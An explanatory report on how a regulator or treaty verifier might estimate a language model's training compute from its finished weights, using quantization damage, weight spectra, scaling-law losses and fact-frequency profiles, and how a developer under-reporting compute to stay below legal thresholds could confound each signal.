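# Estimating a Model's Training Compute from Several Signals When the Developer May Be Evading

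## What would a verifier read from finished weights, and what might a developer hide?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Governments use it as a rough guide to how powerful a model may be, and several laws now impose duties when it exceeds a fixed amount. The figure normally comes from the developer. If a verifier, such as a regulator or the other party to a treaty, distrusts that figure and has only the finished model, it has to estimate the training compute from the model itself.

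A verifier might estimate training compute from four measurable properties: how much rounding the weights to fewer bits degrades the model, the spectra of its weight matrices, its losses on ordinary text, and its capability. No published estimator appears to have both combined all four and been tested against a developer trying to fool it. The case for such an estimator therefore rests on studies of single signals, derivation, and experience in machine-learning security.

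### From parameters to operations

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poor those predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. If the model gave the right token a one-in-four chance, the loss for that token is about 1.39, and if it gave a one-in-two chance, the loss is about 0.69. Training means feeding the model text, computing the loss, and slightly adjusting every parameter in the direction that lowers it.

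Developers do most of a model's training in pretraining, on trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, and expected that share to fall.

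The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for fractional numbers. For a dense transformer, the standard language-model design in which every parameter works on every token, a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains the factor of six. Running the model forward over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. The formula leaves out some of the work that transformers do on long texts, but this is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵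 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

In mixture-of-experts models, where only some of the parameters handle each token, N is the number of active parameters. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. In a worked example from its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) counts 61 billion tokens passed through a model 164 times as ten trillion tokens.

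Suppose a developer hands over a dense model with 70 billion parameters and declares that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It was actually trained on 40 trillion, which took 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put it over a legal threshold of 10²⁵. Neither token count is unrealistic, since the Commission's examples include much smaller models trained on 18 to 36 trillion tokens.

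The verifier can count the parameters, so the dispute is only about D, the number of training tokens. The model crosses the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Its true compute is 2.7 times the declared figure but only 1.7 times the threshold. An estimate centred on the true value and accurate to within a factor of two would run from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would rule out the declared figure without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

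### What the law asks, and whom it asks

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the usual case for regulating by compute, which is that compute tracks capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The EU adopted the idea in its AI Act. *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, consolidated text of 27 July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

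California's threshold is ten times higher than the European one. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so only the European one is a concern for its developer. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In 2025, when both measures were still bills, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that New York's had a dollar threshold and California's did not. New York settled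 its final text only in 2026, so the bill's figures are an unreliable guide to the statute.

All these numbers depend on a count made largely by the developer. The European Commission lets providers choose the method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. An honest error of that size can't explain the example, because 6.3 × 10²⁴ plus 30% is 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is still under the threshold.

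The Commission can request documents and evaluate models itself. Erben and colleagues suggest that it compare the provider's figure from the formula above with its figure from the hardware (number of chips × peak speed × time × the fraction of peak speed achieved). They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, but they concede that honest figures can differ by a factor of two and that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting. A figure falsified by a factor of 2.7 would easily pass this test. The developer could also understate the hardware figure without falsifying its chip-hours, by claiming a lower utilisation, which typically ranges from 20 to 60% of peak in language-model training. If the real run achieved 40%, the developer could report the true number of chips and the true duration but claim 20%, halving the hardware figure to 8.4 × 10²⁴.

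### Chips, records and weights

Most proposals for checking such claims start with the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system in which firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors sample chips and check that each snapshot belongs to a declared transcript, while governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can accumulate untracked ones.

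Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a way to test the transcript. They found that just after training on a stretch of data, a model predicts it unusually well compared with text it has never seen, and that this advantage then fades. A verifier with the successive checkpoints can therefore check whether the model trained on each stretch of data when the developer says it did. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The frauds they consider include the "data addition attack", in which a developer reports one dataset and secretly trains on more, as in the 40-trillion-token example. They tested the method on small models, GPT-2 and members of the Pythia family, and do not claim that it is provably robust.

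Treaties between states demand more of verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips did, a verifier re-runs part of the declared work, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. They think physical inspections could start at once, but most of the mechanisms need years of research first. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes tapping data-centre networks and having the operator commit to encrypted fingerprints of the traffic, which a verifier could later challenge at random. He also doubts that checking total FLOP is enough, because the total reveals little about whether a state has deployed a forbidden model or put a permitted one to forbidden use. The same objection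 applies to any compute estimate made from the weights.

Where such systems work, they are more effective than weight inspection. On a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips, the size Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the declared run would take about 11 days at 40% utilisation and the real one about 30. That 19-day difference would be hard to hide from someone monitoring the cluster.

But monitoring has to be in place during the run, so monitoring installed in 2027 can't provide evidence about a run in 2026. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments may be unable to locate many of them. Cloud companies could supply usage data, but Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that the data is less useful when the developer and cloud company are the same firm. Finished weights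 become the only evidence when the run predates the monitoring, used untracked chips, or took place beyond the verifier's legal reach, and the developer has lost its records or nobody believes them. A model that anyone can download may well be in this position. In other cases, weights could still serve as one of the few cross-checks that don't depend on the developer's paperwork.

### Who knows what

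The verifier has the complete weights and the code to run them. It can feed the model any text, round the weights of a copy, fine-tune another copy, and compare the results with those from comparable models whose training history is known, if any exist. It doesn't have the training data, the logs, the intermediate checkpoints or a trustworthy account of the training recipe.

It is prudent to assume that the developer has all of those and also knows the estimator, since a regulator that fines a company based on a measurement will probably have to explain the measurement. An adaptive adversary can then run the estimator privately, change something, run it again, and submit the version that passes. Cankaya raises a similar worry about hardware, where an attacker can rehearse on a replica. The hardware attacker must still succeed against the live system afterwards, whereas a developer can rehearse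 on the same weights that the verifier will measure.

The developer wants to use or sell the model, which limits how it can disguise the training. Damaging the model until it looks half-trained would defeat that purpose, so what the developer gives up for each disguise, the evasion cost, matters as much as whether a disguise exists. The developer also wants to stay out of trouble. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that cheats only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party stays honest when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the gain from cheating, so a test can deter cheating without being certain to detect it.

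A developer usually wants its model to look less trained than it is, because under a threshold law extra compute can only add duties. Erben and colleagues list under-reporting first among their two concerns about non-compliance. The opposite motive appears in the older problem of "proof of learning", which Choi and colleagues build on. There, someone claims ownership of a model by showing that they did at least as much work as training it required, and a cheater has done less. Techniques designed to detect missing work may fail against a developer who is hiding extra work.

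The verifier mainly wants a lower bound on training compute, because a developer may make a heavily trained model look less trained. Weights that appear to come from 15 trillion tokens of training might be exactly that, or they might be a disguised 40-trillion-token model. Weights that appear to come from 40 trillion tokens are harder for the developer to explain away, though it will try, by pointing to an unusual optimizer or better data. Such factors can affect the estimate, so a mismatch with the developer's claim doesn't prove fraud by itself.

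### Compute that leaves little trace

Even a perfect reading of the weights would measure a narrower category of compute than the law counts. The European Commission distinguishes compute that directly contributes to parameter updates from cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities and is the figure used for the systemic-risk threshold. Weights are the product of the updates, so they can be expected to record only the updates reliably.

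Developers can train a model on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. If the text isn't public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the rejected samples. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100, although the finished model was never trained on the other 90. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case.

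Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Each attempt the model makes during training is called a rollout. Generating one takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six. If a developer generates ten rollouts of equal length for each one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%, but affects the weights only through the choice of which rollouts to keep. SB 53 explicitly mentions reinforcement learning, and the Commission's general rule seems to cover the rollouts too. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months.

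Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", can mislead a verifier who infers training compute from ability alone. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, so such a verifier would wrongly accuse its developer of hiding a training run. The Commission does not require providers to count the teacher's training, or failed experiments that informed the staff but produced nothing else. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that exemptions like these encourage developers to game the rules and that both should be counted. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct cost of under $6 million left out the more powerful model it learned from. This is a reasonable argument about policy, but a hidden teacher does not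 violate the current European rules.

A developer who does mean to cheat could cause the reverse error. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model really was trained on only 15 trillion tokens, but some of them came from a private 405-billion-parameter generator. Reaching the European threshold would take another 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the generator would use in writing about 4.6 trillion tokens. If the developer kept one in ten, those tokens would make up 3% of the training data. The declared token count would be true, and all four signals could be consistent with it, even though the model was over the threshold.

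## What do quantization damage and weight spectra say about the length of training?

In the 70-billion-parameter example, the verifier has to tell whether the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens or 40 trillion. Two of the four signals need little besides the weights. The weight spectrum can be computed from the weights alone, and measuring quantization sensitivity (how much rounding the weights damages the model) also takes some ordinary text.

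### Rounding and its damage

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces it with a coarser number with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory to run. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, lays an evenly spaced grid over a weight matrix's range and moves each weight to the nearest grid value. If the largest weight is 0.7, a 4-bit grid has steps of 0.1 and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. A 3-bit grid has steps of about 0.23, so the same weight becomes 0.23. More complex methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text through the model. GPTQ then looks for rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible, even if individual weights move further.

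The damage, δ, is the loss after rounding minus the loss before it, on the same text. If δ is 0.2, the geometric mean probability of the right token has fallen to about 82% of what it was (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82).

There is a simple reason to expect damage to depend on training. By the end, the weights sit near the bottom of a valley, where a tiny push in any direction barely changes the loss. The cost of rounding then depends on how steeply the sides of the valley rise:

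δ ≈ ½ × Σ hᵢεᵢ²

Here εᵢ is the rounding error in weight i and hᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that weight. (The full expression also has terms for pairs of weights.) The rounding method and the number of bits determine the errors, while training determines the curvature. If longer training increased the curvature, quantization damage would indicate how long the model was trained.

### A law for the damage, and its inverse

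Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that damage does grow with training. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, quantized them with GPTQ, and fitted this formula:

δ = k × (D^γD / N^γN) × exp(−P/γpost)

P is the number of bits after rounding, and k and the three γs are constants. The fitted γD is 0.51 and γN is 0.34, so doubling the tokens raises the damage by 42% and doubling the parameters lowers it by 21%. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4. The formula accounts for 97% of the variation in damage (R² = 0.97), though only among the models they fitted it to. Many of their 465 training runs tested training at low precision, including many of the runs with their largest models, which have up to 1.7 billion parameters.

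*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang et al., 2024) found almost the same exponent in different models. Ouyang and colleagues used Pythia, a public family whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They quantized 20 checkpoints from each of six models to 2, 3 and 4 bits. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the last checkpoint of each came after 206 billion tokens. Damage grew as the 0.53 power of the token count. The researchers also proposed using damage to gauge how far a model's training has gone, which is close to what a verifier wants.

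Solving the formula for D gives the number of tokens:

D = (δ × N^γN × exp(P/γpost) / k)^(1/γD)

The verifier can count N and choose P, so it only has to measure the damage δ. But the outer exponent, which is 1.88 when γD is 0.53, magnifies errors in δ, so a damage reading 10% too high gives a token count 20% too high. To get within a factor of two of the true token count, the verifier needs a reading no more than about 45% too high or 31% too low. It can easily measure a loss more accurately than that, so the main problem is error in the constants.

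Going from 15 to 40 trillion tokens should multiply the damage by 2.67^0.53, or 1.68. To make the real run look like the declared one, the developer would have to cut the damage by about 41%. A cut of about 24% would make it look like a run of 24 trillion tokens, just under the European threshold. These figures are extrapolations, because 40 trillion tokens is nearly 200 times the longest training in the Pythia fit and about 1,500 times the longest in Kumar and colleagues' fit. However, the tokens per parameter, 214 declared and 571 real, fall within the range that both teams covered.

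The constants are even less safe to extrapolate than the exponent. If a 7-billion-parameter reference model and the 70-billion-parameter model show the same damage, the larger model had 4.8 times as many training tokens by Kumar and colleagues' constants, but 2.7 times as many by Ouyang and colleagues'. Even within the Pythia study, the estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model with a 4-bit damage of 0.3 differ. The general formula gives about 22 trillion tokens and the table of predictions gives 32 trillion, and the legal threshold falls between the two. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, because such constants depend heavily on architecture and data.

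Quantization also seems to damage large models less than predicted. According to the Pythia study's table, rounding a 70-billion-parameter model to 3 bits should raise its loss by 0.5 after only 4 trillion training tokens, which would cut the probability of the right token by about 40%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, cite a test in which 3-bit GPTQ lowered that model's average score on five benchmarks only from 79.0 to 77.0, while the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 73.7 to 59.2. Benchmark scores aren't losses, but damage on the predicted scale should have lowered them much more. A verifier who relied on the Pythia study's constants would probably mistake a large model's normal damage for a sign of short training and underestimate its training compute, as an evading developer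 would want.

### Tokens or learning rate?

The token count may not be the main cause of the damage. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that earlier work confused its effect with that of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower this rate either gradually throughout training or quickly after a long constant phase. The researchers measured damage along the training runs of six open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, damage rose early, stayed nearly level through about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate began to fall.

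They then ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. At several points from 12 billion tokens onwards, they copied the model and finished training the copy by lowering the rate. The finished models had similar damage, although the longest run had about eight times the tokens of the shortest. With an exponent of 0.53, the longest run should have had three times the damage. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' analysis with both kinds of schedule. Damage clearly rose with tokens under the original gradual schedule. With a constant rate and a late decay, it rose more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and hardly at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

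Part of the original finding still holds. Kumar and colleagues also tried a linear decay schedule, and damage in their smallest model still grew with tokens. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw damage vary with training length in their gradual-decay runs, though the peak learning rate mattered more. The Pythia result is weaker evidence, since checkpoints from the middle of a run can differ in learning rate as well as in tokens. γD probably depends on the schedule and ranges from nearly zero to about 0.5. As it shrinks, estimating tokens from damage becomes too imprecise to be useful. With γD at 0.1, a 10% error in damage would change the token estimate by a factor of 2.6.

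This undermines the lower bound the verifier wants. A model with high damage may have had a long run or just a steep final decay, and a developer could truthfully say that steep decays are normal practice.

Evidence from developers' finished models is mixed. Zhou and colleagues quantized several of these models to 3 bits and measured how much of its above-chance benchmark score each one kept. The table lists their results with the token counts that Meta and Alibaba have published.

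| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Round-to-nearest | AWQ | GPTQ | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 60.0% | 72.6% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 39.3% | 73.4% | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 40.0% | 83.9% | 82.3% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 37.9% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 91.2% |

With round-to-nearest, Llama 2 kept far more of its score than the other three models, as the law predicts. Those three kept nearly equal shares of their scores, even though their token counts run from 15 to 36 trillion, close to the range in dispute in the example. The better methods hide even Llama 2's advantage. Under GPTQ, Qwen2.5 7B kept slightly more of its score than Llama 2 7B, despite nine times as much training. Four models from two developers are limited evidence, but a verifier should probably prefer plain rounding, because the better methods work by repairing the damage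 the verifier is trying to measure.

### What else moves the damage

The verifier controls some nuisance factors, including the number of bits and the test material. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters under GPTQ and found that they lost no performance at 8 bits and nearly all of it at 2, so only the settings in between can distinguish models. The test material matters for benchmarks, since Llama 3 8B at 3 bits under GPTQ kept 85% of its score on commonsense tasks but 58% on tests of knowledge. The choice of material seems to matter less for ordinary text, where Ouyang and colleagues measured almost identical damage on two different collections.

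The training recipe is harder to deal with. Kumar and colleagues found that training at low precision produces weights that tolerate rounding better. Their extended formula multiplies the damage by a factor of roughly

1 − exp(−c × (Ptrain − P))

where Ptrain is the precision of the weights during training and c is another constant. The factor is zero when the two precisions are equal, so a model trained at 4 bits would show no damage at 4 bits. The verifier could go down to 3 bits instead, because damage returns quickly once there is any gap.

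Averaging several versions of the weights lowers damage too. The developers of OLMo 2 built their larger models that way, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found less damage in the averages than in any of the individual versions. The stages after pretraining also affect damage, although they are usually short by comparison. In SmolLM3, damage fell when the developers extended the model to longer texts, rose in a phase that taught it general reasoning, and fell again through fine-tuning and preference training.

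Another routine choice is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Kumar and colleagues set it at 0.1 because earlier work suggested that some quantization findings were artefacts of too little decay. Their main runs all used the Adam optimizer and a batch of 256 sequences per step, so the fitted law doesn't cover other optimizers or batch sizes. Developers make all these choices for ordinary reasons, though someone might also make them to evade an estimate.

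### Singular values and random matrices

Measuring the weight spectrum doesn't require choosing a number of bits or a rounding method. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some directions and shrinking others. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks them. A matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is no larger than n, has m singular values.

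Before training, developers fill the matrices with random numbers, and mathematicians know what spectrum to expect from those. If the entries are independent and have variance σ², nearly all the singular values of a large matrix fall between ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m). The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their density within that range:

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m σ² ν)

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02 should have singular values between zero and about 2.56. If the verifier finds a singular value of 10, chance can't explain it. The verifier can use this range as a baseline without relying on the developer's records.

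Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared trained image classifiers with that baseline. Most of the singular values still looked random after training. They roughly kept the Marchenko–Pastur shape, and the gaps between neighbouring values also matched random matrix theory. The networks seemed to store what they had learned in a few large singular values beyond the random range. Thamm and colleagues caution that a random-looking spectrum doesn't prove that nothing was learned, because a network can learn to copy another network with random weights perfectly and still look random.

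In a large language model, the random-looking bulk of the weight spectrum is probably not a remnant of the starting weights. Under the usual form of weight decay, every training step multiplies each weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay strength. With typical values of 0.0003 and 0.1, the starting weights shrink to 37% of their size in about 33,000 steps. At 16 million tokens per step, that takes about 530 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 28 times as many. The falling learning rate slows the shrinking, but the starting weights would still have almost vanished in both the declared and the real run.

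The bulk of the spectrum would then reflect a balance between weight decay and the noise in recent updates. That balance depends much more on the learning rate, batch size and decay strength than on the length of the run. This is a rough calculation, not a measurement, but it suggests looking for any trace of the run's length in the largest singular values.

### Heavy tails

In many modern networks, the large singular values form a long tail rather than a few separate outliers. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that this tail follows a power law, in which the density of the squared singular values x falls in proportion to x^−α. If α is 3, doubling x divides the density by eight, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The standard estimate is

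α = 1 + r / Σ ln(xᵢ/xmin)

where r is the number of values above a chosen cut-off, xmin. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, review evidence that such tail measures predict a model's quality without any training or test data.

But quality doesn't measure training length, and the tail may stop changing long before training ends. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tracked α in small translation models, with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters, over 205 passes through the same corpus. A heavy tail formed early, and the fitted values began to settle after about 50 passes, with three-quarters of the compute still to come. A signal like that could distinguish a barely trained model from a trained one, but not a model trained on 15 trillion tokens from one trained on 40 trillion. Repeated passes over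 a small corpus are a poor stand-in for trillions of fresh tokens, though.

The newest evidence on language models comes from *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), which derives a score from the final layer's weights alone. In its simplest form, the score depends on the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values divided by their geometric mean. This ratio is 1 when all the values are equal and grows as they spread out. During the training of two Pythia models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, the score followed the test loss with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because loss mostly falls during training, and anything else that moves steadily in one direction will correlate with it.

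The comparison between finished models is weaker. A lower score should mean a better model, and the score's correlation with accuracy was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. With only six models in each group, chance would produce correlations that strong more than one time in twenty. The Pythia models were also all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparing them can't show how the score changes with training length.

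It is also unclear whether longer training makes the tail heavier. The spectral model in both papers has two shape parameters, κ and β. In Hodgkinson and colleagues' account, the tail gets heavier as κ falls. Wilson and colleagues found that κ rose as Pythia trained, while the ratio κ/β stayed near the value that is optimal under their theory. One of their theorems implies that, with the ratio held there, a higher κ makes the spectrum more even. A verifier who expects the exponent to move in one direction with more training tokens could get the direction wrong, at least for the final layer.

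### Are the tails power laws?

If the tail isn't a true power law, α depends on where the analyst starts the tail, and two experts could derive different values from the same weights. Thamm and colleagues tested for a power law with the Hill estimator, which computes the tail's slope from different stretches of it. A power law would give the same slope over a long stretch, but they found no such stretch in most of their networks. Their networks were image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models.

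Hodgkinson et al. concede that other distributions can be impossible to tell from power laws in practice. Their theory predicts a truncated power law for trained weight matrices, in which an exponential factor eventually cuts off the tail. He et al. found that a power law fitted their data better than an exponential, but that is a weak test, since a log-normal distribution could also fit better than an exponential. A verifier could avoid this problem by using a measure that assumes no particular distribution, such as the ratio of means or the size of the largest singular value.

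That would still leave the other causes of a heavy tail. Hodgkinson and colleagues identify three: correlations in the training data, a low "temperature" (less randomness in the optimization) late in training, and structure imposed by the model's design. Only temperature is obviously connected to the length of training, and the learning rate and batch size should affect it too. They also note that different architectures trained on the same data show different exponents. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can remove the signal. Wilson and colleagues found no link between their score and accuracy in image models that used dropout just before the final layer, or in vision transformers.

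The optimizer probably affects the spectrum too. Muon, which some developers now use instead of Adam, makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so it should leave a different spectrum than Adam after the same number of tokens. Weight decay and the learning rate can shift both the spectrum and the quantization damage, so the two estimates of training length may be wrong together, and combining them may reduce the error less than if they were independent.

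The branching runs by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues would make a good test of whether a spectral measure tracks training tokens. The finished models share their size, data and type of schedule but differ in length of training, so a measure that tracked tokens would have to have different values for them.

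## What do a model's losses and abilities say about its training compute?

Loss should be a more direct guide to how long training lasted than quantization damage or weight spectra, because training is designed to lower loss. The other two are by-products of training, and both are sensitive to the learning rate. Loss is probably also the best understood of the four signals, because developers use the relationship between loss and training to plan their largest runs.

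### The scaling law for loss

DeepMind researchers published the usual formula in 2022, in the study that introduced their Chinchilla model:

L = A × N^−α + B × D^−β + E

E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model or how long its training, because no model can predict text perfectly. The term with N is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training tokens. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the formula to 245 of the Chinchilla runs and found A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, E = 1.8172, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672.

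With those constants, the 70-billion-parameter model has an unavoidable loss of 1.817, and its limited size adds 0.082. Limited training adds 0.031 after the declared 15 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.930, or 0.022 after the actual 40 trillion, for a total of 1.921. The hidden 25 trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP, lowered the loss by half a percent.

A verifier could detect a difference that small. If the losses of single tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5, averaging over about six million tokens brings the sampling error down to 0.001. The trouble comes when the verifier solves the formula for D:

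D = (B / (L − E − A × N^−α))^(1/β)

The denominator is a measured quantity minus two estimated ones, and for the real run it is only 0.022. If E is off by 0.01, the model trained on 40 trillion tokens appears to have had either 14 trillion or 215 trillion, depending on the direction of the error.

E depends on the text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same formula to 117 models trained on computer code and found an E of 0.2193, about an eighth of the value for the Chinchilla data. A developer's training mixture will differ from the verifier's test text in its share of code, its languages and its sources, and any of these differences could easily shift the average loss by 0.01. The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict. The verifier should therefore compare losses per byte of text.

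The formula may also be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Code* tried an alternative called Farseer, in which the effect of more data depends on the size of the model. Both formulas fitted the 117 runs well, with average errors of 1.03% for the Chinchilla form and 0.82% for Farseer. But for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of code, the Chinchilla form predicts a loss of 0.23 and Farseer predicts 0.18. That gap is much larger than the 0.002 drop in loss that the Chinchilla form predicts from increasing the data to 40 trillion tokens.

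### How far the fits can be trusted

The constants are uncertain even with the right formula. The original Chinchilla study put β at about 0.28, below the refitted 0.37. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the data separately for each model size, and most values of β fell between 0.3 and 0.6. The extra tokens in the real run would cut the data term by 25% if β were 0.3 and by 44% if it were 0.6.

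Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how this kind of uncertainty affects extrapolation. For each of four published series of training runs, they looked for other constants that fitted the data at least as well as those the standard procedure returned. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' predictions of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure stops before reaching the best fit, but in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. Their algorithm returns the whole range of near-optimal predictions, and a verifier should report that range instead of a single curve.

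The choice of reference models also matters. Developers often train a series of small models at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, such as 20. N and D then rise together, and because α and β are close, it is hard to tell from the data how much of the improvement came from each. A verifier who knows N needs the effect of D alone. For *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text, and released all the checkpoints. In 97.3% of comparisons, series that varied size and tokens independently predicted the losses of other models better than series confined to fixed ratios.

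Kricheli and colleagues also devised a test of whether a series covers enough ratios. The small models trained to predict OLMo's performance, at four ratios from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, fail it. So do 12 of the other 23 published designs they checked. Most of these failures are mild, and they don't consider such fits unusable. The Chinchilla runs pass, but their ratios stop at 341. That range includes the declared run, at 214, but not the real one, at 571.

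A verifier could avoid extrapolating by training its own 70-billion-parameter reference model on 15 trillion tokens. That would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the developer claims to have used.

### Looking at single tokens

The average loss doesn't show which predictions improved. A fall of 0.009 could mean that every token became slightly easier to predict, or that one token in 320 became 20 times as probable while the others stayed the same. Late in training, the second is probably closer to the truth, because common words, grammar and famous facts occur so often that a model learns them early, and what remains to be learned is rare. This is why it helps to examine the loss profile, the pattern of losses across individual tokens or kinds of text.

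Theorists have used a simple model of this process to explain why loss follows a power law. Suppose a language model learns a fact after seeing it m times. If m is 100, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens learns the facts that occur at least once every 150 billion tokens, and one trained on 40 trillion learns those that occur at least once every 400 billion. Suppose also that the frequency of the r-th most common fact falls as r^−(1+a). The loss due to facts not yet learned then falls as D^(−a/(1+a)), which matches the fitted β of 0.37 if a is about 0.58.

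In this model, the part of the loss that depends on D is only 30% smaller in the real run than in the declared one, but the boundary between known and unknown facts moves by the full factor of 2.7. A verifier who located that boundary to within a factor of 1.5 would know D to within that same factor.

To find the boundary, the verifier could write questions about thousands of facts, sort them by how often each fact appears in public web text, and find the frequency below which the model usually fails to answer. The verifier could estimate m by asking the same questions of every checkpoint in model families that have public checkpoints. Pythia's runs stop at 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the declared run. Some of the open families that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used for their quantization study go up to 15 trillion, so they could calibrate the test for the declared run but not for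 the real one. This method has only been worked out on paper and would need a trial on those checkpoints before anyone relied on it.

The main weakness is that a fact's frequency on the web may differ from its frequency in the training data. Developers filter web pages, remove duplicates and repeat the sources they value. If a developer trained the model on an encyclopedia five times, facts from it would make the estimated run five times too long. If the hidden 25 trillion tokens were mostly code, the model's knowledge of minor historical figures would barely change. The number of exposures a model needs probably also depends on its size, so small reference models could give the wrong m.

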